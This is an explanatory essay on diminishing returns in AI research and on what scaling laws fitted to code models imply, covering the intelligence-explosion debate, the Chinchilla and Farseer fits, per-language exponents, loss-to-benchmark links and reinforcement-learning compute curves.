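# Diminishing returns in AI development, and what scaling laws for code models show about them

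## How AI progress is produced and where its returns can diminish

Diminishing returns set in when each additional unit of an input yields less improvement than the last. The inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) development are research labour, computing power and data. The main product is the large language model, a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and write computer code. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so they do part of the labour of AI development. Whether this speeds up progress for long depends on how steeply the returns to each input fall and how fast the inputs grow.

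### What goes in and what comes out

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, the developer feeds the model text or code in small fragments called tokens, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Loss measures how badly the model predicts tokens it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data, and the compute-optimal ratio D/N is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

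Compute means arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers use it for final training runs, experiments that test research ideas, and inference, which means running finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the other 90% going to experiments.

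*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes two ways to turn these inputs into better AI. The first is to apply more compute and data to the same methods. For example, GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, but it could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced rambling text. The second is to improve the software, which here includes the model's structure, the training method, the choice of data and the programs that let a model use tools.

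Some software progress improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. A company can use such a gain to build a cheaper model of the same quality or a more capable one at the same cost.

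New abilities are harder to quantify. One common measure is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### How AI work returns to the research process

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at the company, which develops the Claude models. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Over the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) wrote and edited whole files. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figures, in which the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The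 share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Research effort here means the effective amount of research labour, human or automated. An AI agent that writes an experiment, launches it and reads the results supplies research effort, and running the agent uses inference compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

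Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which in turn produces better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this feedback loop in elasticities, where each elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. They multiply the elasticities along the loop, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, which can be positive or negative. Progress accelerates on its own only if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency ends up raising the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. If better software alone caused this acceleration, with hardware and human staff fixed, it would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

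A loop can therefore exist, and even speed up progress, without its improvements compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers make progress faster without changing that number, and rising research difficulty can end a period of compounding.

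### Three kinds of diminishing returns

People who say that AI has hit diminishing returns may mean any of three things, and each has a different remedy.

One place where returns can diminish is the training run. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and use to predict loss from model size, data and compute. It is usually a power law, meaning that multiplying an input by a fixed factor always divides the removable part of the loss by a fixed factor. Suppose the exponent is 0.3, close to the value Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found for training data in one of their fits to code models in *Scaling Laws for Code*. Ten to the power 0.3 is about 2, so ten times the data roughly halves the removable loss. The example below uses invented starting values and assumes a model large enough that only data matter.

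| Training data (units) | Removable loss | Irreducible loss | Total loss | Loss removed per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | – |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00011 |

Each row halves the removable loss, and each halving requires ten times as much data as the last, so the benefit of each added unit of data drops twentyfold from row to row. Irreducible loss is the part that, according to the fitted law, no amount of data or increase in model size can remove. All of this assumes that methods stay fixed. A better training method shifts the whole curve, so reaching the same loss takes fewer resources.

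Better methods come from research, which has diminishing returns of its own because people find the easy ideas first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the fishing-out effect. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required ever more researchers. Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show that AI progress could still speed up, because efficiency gains let the same chips run more automated researchers. In the example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Ideas get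 harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce. Economists summarise this balance in a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

Parallel work also loses value when two teams make the same discovery, since the second copy is worth almost nothing, and when some steps cannot begin until others finish. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can start.

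The standard equation for the growth of ideas, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, keeps the two effects apart:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology (in this case algorithmic efficiency), L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures crowding. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace of progress. The exponent β measures fishing-out, and the larger it is, the more each past success slows the next one. The two effects can be told apart by comparing ten people working for one year with one person working for ten years, which is the same amount of labour. If the ten achieve less, the shortfall comes from working in parallel, because the ideas that remain after the easy ones have been found are equally hard for both.

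Even so, Trammell thinks the equation overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress. It allows progress at any speed given enough researchers, but he argues that only a limited number can do useful work at any one time. Better tools for dividing and combining the work can raise that limit, but building them also takes research. He says the limit has barely been studied, and proposes measuring it by having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one well-defined problem for a fixed period.

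### Falling returns and steady progress

Returns per unit of input can fall while the pace of progress over time holds steady or rises. In the table, each tenfold increase in data halves the removable loss. A developer who multiplies the data tenfold every two years therefore halves that loss every two years, indefinitely, even though each added unit of data reduces it by less than the one before. If the tenfold increase comes every year instead, the pace doubles, but returns to added data diminish just as steeply.

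Progress takes longer if the growth in data slows. If the developer adds only 1,000 units a year after reaching 1,000, the next halving of the loss takes nine years and the one after that takes ninety. If the data stop growing, the loss stays where it is until someone finds a better method.

Research labour behaves a little differently, because a fixed staff keeps making discoveries. In the equation with β = 1, such a staff raises efficiency by the same amount every year, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. If the staff grows by a constant percentage each year, efficiency eventually grows by a constant percentage too.

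AI progress has depended on growth of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. Most of their estimates for growth in algorithmic efficiency are near threefold a year, but they range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. AI abilities can therefore follow a straight line on a chart while returns fall steadily, if budgets grow fast enough to compensate, so such a line is not evidence that returns are constant.

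In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon as growing in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates are outdated because they extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. The proportionality is the more useful result, but it assumes that experiment compute is the only constraint on research, which rules out a software-driven acceleration.

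Software progress might also slow if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in method help mainly in large training runs. In the extreme version of their model, an improvement provides no benefit until someone has enough compute to use it. They also mention a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to be able to do large runs.

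### What the two sides expect

Steve Newman's essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was current, makes the sceptical case. Newman argues that feedback loops are common but nearly always die out. He imagines a manufacturer with costs of $10 million a year that spends $5 million on research and becomes 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself and cannot fund a self-sustaining cycle of improvement. He expects AI to meet several limits at once: the easy improvements will be gone, human writing will be of little use for training systems that are already as capable as the people who wrote it, and large numbers of virtual researchers will have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

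The last of these points depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1 for labour and experiment compute, the scarcer of the two limits overall progress. Newman guesses that human-level AI researchers might double the speed of progress for some years, or might only keep the existing pace going a little longer. He allows that superhuman researchers could change this.

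Chan and colleagues, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, list much the same obstacles and draw a different conclusion. They name four frictions:

- On diminishing returns to research, they judge from limited data and simple models that a fully automated workforce could probably outgrow them.
- On compute and data, they find the evidence mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a software-driven explosion looks impossible, and nobody yet knows whether they do.
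- Tasks that resist automation need not be decisive if the automation of everything else moves quickly enough, though the support for this is theoretical.
- Slow processes such as training runs, which can last three months or more, may have workarounds, and here they have no direct evidence at all.

They also say that the productivity gains so far fall short of what an explosion would require.

The two sides mostly agree on the size of the automated workforce. Newman estimates that it would be equivalent to about a million people. Chan and colleagues estimate some 20 million researchers by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's chips could generate in a day, around ten trillion, by the roughly half a million that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. Their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute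 to run than today's. The two sides disagree about what millions of researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

Scaling curves also do not settle whether AI progress will accelerate or slow. Those who expect acceleration can point to how smooth the curves are. Luo and colleagues saw no sign of saturation in code models across the sizes they tested, and broader measures of ability have risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. But this means each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by about the same factor, which is the sceptics' complaint. It is also hard to tell from the trend how far away a plateau is, since the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth.

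One of Newman's own tests was whether AI would move beyond routine coding to higher-level research. That has started to happen. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted, in some situations, more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. Newman also said that progress which depends on exponentially rising investment would count against a takeoff. This is hard to judge because compute and software improved together throughout the period the data covers. Chan and colleagues concede that estimates from those years may attribute gains to better software that actually came from more compute. If so, the returns to research would be lower once compute stopped growing.

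## What the scaling laws fitted to code models found

Researchers fitted scaling laws to ordinary text before they fitted them to code. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute. It advised developers with more compute to use most of it for a bigger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), which drew on over 400 trained models, found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times as large that was trained with about the same compute on far less text.

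Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule regardless of the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made models trained on less data look worse than they could have been, and biased the recommendation towards large models. Developers can therefore fit a smooth curve and still draw the wrong conclusion from it about how to use their compute budget.

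In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on text and then on Python, and measured how much extra Python data the text was worth. That amount also followed a power law, and text helped most where Python was scarce. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, a family of GPT models further trained on public Python files. The models' loss on unseen code fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of about 0.13. The formula had no term for irreducible loss, so halving the loss would take about 200 times as many parameters. Neither study was designed to find the best ratio of training code to parameters.

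### 117 models trained on code

Luo and colleagues trained 117 models from scratch, combining nine model sizes with thirteen amounts of data. They give the sizes as 0.2 billion to 3.8 billion parameters, but the largest model in their list of runs has 3.2 billion. The amounts of data range from 2 billion to 128 billion tokens. The largest run on the list used about a thousand times the compute of the smallest, and the whole project took roughly 13,600 GPU-days.

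All the models share one architecture, and their learning rates were set with a published formula based on model size and amount of data, which guards against the kind of error Hoffmann and colleagues had found. The training code came from public GitHub repositories up to November 2023. Luo and colleagues removed synthetic code and cut back the most repetitive languages, reducing HTML from 260 billion tokens to 13 billion. This left 895.5 billion tokens in total. They shuffled the data once and took as much as each run needed from the start, so the mix of code stayed the same as the quantity grew.

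They measured loss on 6.3 million tokens of private code that experienced engineers had written for production use. The code came from *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the separate question of whether lower loss means better programming. Because the code was private, it was unlikely to have leaked into the training data, and a search for near-duplicates reduced that risk further. But it is only one codebase, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that no single source can represent all code.

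They then fitted two formulas to the results. The older one has the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used for text:

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

L is the loss, and 0.2193 is its irreducible part. The next term, the model term, shrinks as parameters increase, and the last, the data term, shrinks as training tokens increase.

In this Chinchilla form, ten times the data halves the data term whether the model is small or large. The newer formula, Farseer, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets this effect vary with model size. It adds the loss a model of a given size would reach with unlimited data to a data term whose starting size and exponent both depend on model size. In the version fitted to code, a model with 0.2 billion parameters would level off at a loss of about 0.28, and its data exponent is 0.35. A model with 3.8 billion parameters would level off at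 about 0.18, but its data exponent is only 0.18, so it needs far more data to approach its lower limit.

Farseer's average error on the measured losses of the 117 runs was 0.82%, compared with 1.03% for the Chinchilla form. The gap is not strong evidence for Farseer by itself, because Farseer has nine adjustable parameters and the Chinchilla form has five, and a more flexible formula will usually fit the same points more closely.

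### What it costs to halve the removable loss

The Chinchilla form has fixed exponents, so each halving of a term takes the same multiple of parameters or tokens. Halving the model term takes 2^(1/0.4853), or about 4.2, times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.2983), or about 10, times the tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so halving both terms takes about 43 times the compute.

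This buys less than it might seem to, because the formula treats most of the loss as irreducible. For a model with 2.27 billion parameters and 341 billion training tokens, it gives:

0.2193 + 0.0154 + 0.0276 = 0.2623

With 43 times the compute, the loss would fall by 8%, to 0.241. Another 43-fold increase, to about 1,800 times the original compute, would lower it by between 4% and 5% more, to 0.230.

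Returns to compute diminish steeply, but more compute kept reducing loss throughout the range that Luo and colleagues tested. The fitted loss falls from about 0.40 for the smallest of the 117 runs to 0.27 for the largest. On logarithmic axes, the measured losses follow nearly straight lines as either model size or data grows. Luo and colleagues also report that the fitted surface for text flattens at large scale while the one for code stays steep, but this comparison is less reliable because they measured the two kinds of loss on different validation sets.

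The formula also implies that a developer with ten times the compute gets the lowest loss by using 2.4 times the parameters and 4.2 times the tokens, so the best D/N ratio rises with compute. With a hundred times the compute of the 2.27-billion-parameter example, the best model would have about 12 billion parameters and train on nearly 7 trillion tokens of code. That is more than seven times as many tokens as the whole training set contains, and the stock of public code is limited. Under the Farseer fit, the best ratio rises even faster.

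### Three larger runs

Luo and colleagues tested whether the formulas held beyond the runs they were fitted to by training three more models, each with the same compute budget of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. One used 20 tokens per parameter, which had become standard for text. Another used 150, the best ratio for code according to Farseer, and the third used 424.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Measured loss | Chinchilla-form prediction | Farseer prediction |
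|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 | 127 | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 2.27 | 341 | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 | 567 | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter did best, but its loss was only 1.2% lower than at a ratio of 20 and 1.8% lower than at 424. Luo and colleagues trained a single model at each ratio, so nobody knows how much the losses would vary between repeated runs. If the differences are real, the Chinchilla-form fit implies that a developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would need about 50% more compute to match the best of the three.

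The best ratio may also be lower than 150. Farseer overestimated the penalty for using too little data and underestimated the penalty for using too much. A parabola through the three measured losses, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, has its lowest point near 80. Three runs are too few to make that estimate reliable, but they suggest that the best ratio is several times higher than the rule for text and that a fairly wide range of ratios works almost as well.

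The Chinchilla form also overestimated the loss of all three models, by 3.5%, 3.4% and 1.7%. Those errors look small only because the constant 0.2193 makes up most of the total. For the best run, the formula predicted 0.043 of removable loss, and the actual figure was 0.0345, a fifth less. Scaling up therefore reduced loss more than the smaller runs had implied. This makes the 43-fold figure less certain, and a new fit could move it either way. A lower constant would leave more loss to remove, but it would probably come with smaller exponents, so each halving would require a larger increase in scale.

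Farseer was within about 1% at all three ratios and almost exact at 150. These models were not used to fit the formula, so this is better evidence for it than its closer fit to the original 117 runs. Luo and colleagues trust the shape of the formula more than the particular values, which they expect to change with the architecture and the training data.

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the finding that code needs more data. It compared coding tasks with questions that test factual knowledge. For a fixed compute budget, the best split favoured more training tokens for code and larger models for knowledge.

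Luo and colleagues attribute code models' need for so much data to repetition in code. A programming language has a limited set of rules, and programmers reuse the same templates and idioms, so a model learns the common patterns early. After that, it has to train on a lot of familiar code to encounter anything new. They think most well-known code models have 32 billion parameters or fewer partly because developers lack the data to train larger ones properly, and partly because tools such as code completion need fast answers.

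The explanation is plausible, but Luo and colleagues did not test it in their 117 runs, since they never varied how repetitive the code was. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* presents a theory that uses measurable properties of text to predict how fast loss falls as data increases, without fitting any parameters. If the same approach worked for code, researchers could check whether the code's repetitiveness accounts for an exponent of about 0.3.

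### Seven programming languages

Two months after Luo and colleagues released their paper, *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined programming languages one at a time. It reports more than 1,000 training runs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens. The work took over 336,000 GPU-hours, or about 14,000 GPU-days, close to what the earlier study used.

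In 420 of the runs, the team trained each model on a single language. For Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust, they combined ten model sizes, from 0.1 billion to 3.1 billion parameters, with six amounts of data, from 2 billion to 64 billion tokens. They fitted a separate Chinchilla-form law to each language.

Python had the largest exponents for model size and data, so its removable loss shrinks fastest as either input grows. Rust's exponents were notably smaller. Yang and colleagues see a general difference between interpreted languages such as Python, which run directly from source code, and compiled languages such as Rust, which a computer must first translate into machine code. They suggest that Rust's strict syntax and explicit types let small models learn it from little data, so further scaling improves predictions less.

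The irreducible loss also differed between languages. It was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues take this order as a ranking of how predictable the languages are. Python programmers have many ways to write the same thing, while C# has strict types and consistent naming conventions.

A single scaling law for "code" therefore averages over languages that behave differently. The irreducible loss of 0.2193 and the exponents that Luo and colleagues found depend partly on their training mix, in which Python made up 8% of the tokens. A mix with more Python would probably have a higher irreducible loss and larger exponents.

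The ranking may depend on the training data. Yang and colleagues used a parallel corpus, in which programs in the other languages match programs in Python. If software produced many of those matching programs, they could be more uniform than the code people write, which would make some languages look more predictable than they are.

### Whether data or model size helps more

Yang and colleagues conclude that, in every language, adding data improves code models more than making them larger. Luo and colleagues found a larger exponent for model size than for data. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an exponent gives only the proportion by which a term shrinks, and the benefit of doubling an input also depends on how large its term is.

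At 1.13 billion parameters and 16 billion tokens, the formula from Luo and colleagues has a model term of 0.022 and a data term of 0.069. Doubling the parameters removes 29% of the model term, or about 0.006. Doubling the tokens removes only 19% of the data term, because the data exponent is smaller, but that is about 0.013, roughly twice the reduction from doubling the parameters.

The same calculation shows that adding data helps more than increasing model size in about 50 of the 60 combinations of size and data that the study used. Most of its models were short of data according to that formula. Yang and colleagues would therefore have found that data helps more even if the formula described their models perfectly.

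The exponents still conflict. Yang and colleagues report one set for all seven languages together, fitted to models' losses on writing and translating code. In that set, the exponent for data is the larger one.

| | Luo and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size | 0.4853 | 0.2186 |
| Exponent for data | 0.2983 | 0.6859 |
| Parameters needed to halve the model term | 4.2 times | 24 times |
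| Tokens needed to halve the data term | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Compute needed to halve both | 43 times | 65 times |
| Best use of ten times the compute | 2.4 times the parameters, 4.2 times the tokens | 5.7 times the parameters, 1.7 times the tokens |

Both sets of exponents imply steeply diminishing returns to compute, but opposite ways of dividing it between parameters and data. A high data exponent means that the data term shrinks quickly as the dataset grows, so a growing compute budget should go mainly to parameters. Yang and colleagues instead read Python's high data exponent as a reason to use larger datasets, which their own formula does not support as compute grows.

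The difference may come from what each team measured. Luo and colleagues tested how well models predict the next token in ordinary production code. The other exponents come from a task that is half translation, in which the model is given a complete program and rewrites it in another language. The original program determines much of the translation, so a model may learn to translate from fewer examples.

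The exponents from Yang and colleagues may also be less reliable. Their translation test began with only 50 Python files, which annotators rewrote by hand in the six other languages. When the team fitted a law to each of the 42 directions of translation, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.07 to 1.32. This spread suggests that the test was too small, or the runs too few, to estimate the exponents precisely. Another of their formulas has an exponent of 6.404, which is probably a misprint, since it would mean that doubling a model's size divides the model term by about 85.

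The learning rate may also matter. The description of the 420 single-language runs covers the architecture and the data but gives no rule for setting the learning rate. If the rate suited small models better than large ones, the large models would have underperformed, and the benefit of size would look smaller than it is.

On balance, the evidence from Luo and colleagues is stronger on how to divide a budget for training on code between parameters and tokens. They tuned each run by a stated rule and directly compared ratios of tokens to parameters at equal compute. Loss was lower with more tokens per parameter than the rule for text recommends. But they used only one mix of languages and one test codebase, and the best ratio for Python alone could be quite different.

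### Whether the loss has a floor

The two formulas that Luo and colleagues fitted disagree most about the limit that loss approaches as scale increases. Loss can never fall below 0.2193 in the Chinchilla form, but in the Farseer form it approaches 0.0000008, which is effectively zero. Based on the Farseer limit, Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be no theoretical ceiling on the performance of code models.

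The runs cannot settle whether the loss has a floor. The lowest loss any model reached was 0.2538, well above the Chinchilla form's floor of 0.2193. Both formulas fit the 117 original runs to within about 1% on average, and their predictions diverge only at scales the study did not cover. The Chinchilla form overestimated the losses of all three larger runs, which is evidence against a floor of 0.2193, but a floor of 0.15 or 0.10 could explain those losses just as well as no floor at all.

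Taken literally, the Farseer fit gives implausible results. With unlimited data, a model with about 29 billion parameters would reach a loss of 0.10, and one with 1.4 trillion would reach 0.01. At a loss of 0.01, the model would almost perfectly predict private code it had never seen, including programmers' names for things and their comments, which the earlier text in a file doesn't fully determine. The formula probably works well near the model sizes used to fit it and fails somewhere beyond them.

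Luo and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a model that can use long contexts could in principle bring its loss close to zero. Their example is a model that reads 4,095 tokens and predicts the next one. There are so many possible sequences of that length that almost every one in a training set occurs only once. Each of these is followed by only one token in the data, which leaves no uncertainty about what comes next.

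This holds for the training data but not for new code. In a long record of coin tosses, almost every sequence of a hundred tosses occurs only once, so only one result follows it. Someone who memorised the record could recite it without a mistake but still couldn't predict the next toss. The loss in these experiments is measured on code outside the training set, so the argument does not show that this loss can fall to zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty may stay above zero for an idealised, endless source of data.

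If there is a floor, it depends on the training data as well as the test code. The Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* relates a model's loss on its training data to its loss on a different test set, using a formula in which the irreducible loss depends on both datasets. The 0.2193 therefore describes how well public GitHub code can prepare a model for one private codebase. Training data closer to the test code could lower it.

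How developers arrange the data may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained some models on shuffled program files and others on files that each contained a program followed by its translation, where one of the two languages was always Python. They then tested translation between other languages, such as Java and Go, which the models had never seen paired. The fitted floor was 0.124 for shuffled files and 0.052 for paired ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two fits may not cover exactly the same language pairs and the study's exponents are unstable, but the paired models also had lower measured losses.

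A larger experiment could at least show which formula from Luo and colleagues works better at scale. It could train a model with 30 billion parameters on all 895.5 billion tokens of their training set, using about 30 times the compute of the three larger runs. For this model, the Chinchilla form predicts a loss of about 0.24 and Farseer predicts about 0.22, a gap far wider than their usual errors. Compared with the best of the three runs, the predicted loss would fall by about 7% under the Chinchilla form and 13% under Farseer. A result near 0.22 would mean that returns diminish more slowly than the Chinchilla form implies, but it would not show whether the loss has a low floor or no floor.

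## From lower loss to longer programming tasks

Even with a scaling law that predicted loss perfectly, a developer would not know which programs a model could write. Loss is an average over the tokens in the test code, and most tokens, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are easy to predict. One wrong token can make a program fail but may hardly affect the average.

Small changes in loss also matter more for long tasks. If the loss is L, a model's typical probability of reproducing n tokens exactly is e^(−nL). In the earlier example, 43 times the compute lowered the loss from 0.262 to 0.241. That raises the probability of reproducing a 10-token line from about 7% to 9%, and it multiplies the probability for a 100-token passage more than eightfold, although it starts near zero. Real tasks accept many different correct programs, so this formula cannot predict a model's score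 on them, and researchers have to measure the link between loss and ability separately.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested whether small models can predict the scores of larger ones. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large text datasets. One formula predicted loss from compute and the D/N ratio. Another converted that loss into an average error rate on 17 tasks, mostly in question answering and language understanding:

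error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the formula to the smaller models. The curve gets steeper as loss falls, so the same reduction in loss removes more errors from a good model than from a poor one.

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama dataset to within 0.05% of its true value, using runs that needed a twentieth of the compute. But when they left the largest of those runs out of the fit, the prediction was off by 10.64%. Individual tasks were harder to predict. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, the predictions were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data.

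Even loss was often hard to predict for code. When the team trained models on filtered English web text, the fitted scaling law predicted their loss on German well but often predicted their loss on code badly.

Xuyang and colleagues studied how loss relates to performance on code tasks, using existing open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured loss in bits per character because models divide code into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not comparable. Their tests covered writing, repairing and explaining code and working out what it does, in several programming languages. Many models lost marks only because they gave answers in an unusable format, so the team first trained each one briefly on 4,995 correctly formatted examples. On one Python benchmark, this training cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

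The logarithm of the combined score rose in a nearly straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.956. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had found a straight line for the score itself in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), with a correlation of −0.93 across several subjects. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier work covered only a short stretch of a curve. They report an average error of 0.115 for a straight line and 0.057 for their curve, but these figures seem to be on different scales, one for scores and the other for logarithms of scores. The fit was also poor for repairing code and for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues say it is not accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its loss.

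If the curve is right, it has the same shape as the one Gadre and colleagues found, and scores rise faster as loss falls. Returns to compute still diminish, however. Suppose halving a model's removable loss raises its score from 40% to 48%. The next halving lowers the loss by only half as much, so it raises the score only to 53%. Under the code-loss formula, each halving takes 43 times as much compute.

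Benchmarks also leave out much of a programmer's job. Their tasks are mostly short and self-contained, with tests that define success, whereas real projects have unclear requirements and large existing codebases. Higher scores don't show whether developers finish more software.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Developers now also use compute in ways that scaling laws for next-token loss do not describe. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Maths problems with known answers and coding problems with tests suit this method, though their supply is limited.

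The largest public study of its returns is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. The team measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

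R is the success rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

B was about 2 in one fit of the best training recipe. With that value, a model has made 50% of its total gain by C_mid, 80% by twice that compute, 94% by four times and 98% by eight times. The third doubling therefore adds about a seventh as much as the first. The fitted ceiling for the best recipe was 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

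The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did letting the model generate up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, although progress was slower at first. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Extrapolating from the first recipe would have predicted a plateau well below what better methods achieved.

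A ceiling is hard to predict because the S-curve, plotted on a logarithmic compute scale, looks almost straight midway between R₀ and A, where it is steepest. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that only a long run can reveal where the curve levels off. They fit the middle stretch instead, and relate its slope to the model's size and loss before reinforcement learning.

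In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared curves with and without a ceiling. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and another on both maths and coding problems. After 200 training steps, both kinds of curve fitted almost equally well. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The copy trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to level off. Predictions for coding benchmarks were less reliable than those for maths.

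Even the straight line, which has no ceiling, shows diminishing returns, because each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The gains eventually stop only if there is a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues extended their runs only twofold, so they could not show how long the straight line continues.

### More attempts and longer reasoning

Compute can also help after training by letting a model try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts solve the problem 63% of the time. A second hundred adds 23 percentage points, and a third adds fewer than 9. The user also needs a way to pick out the correct answer, which is easier for code with good tests than for most other work.

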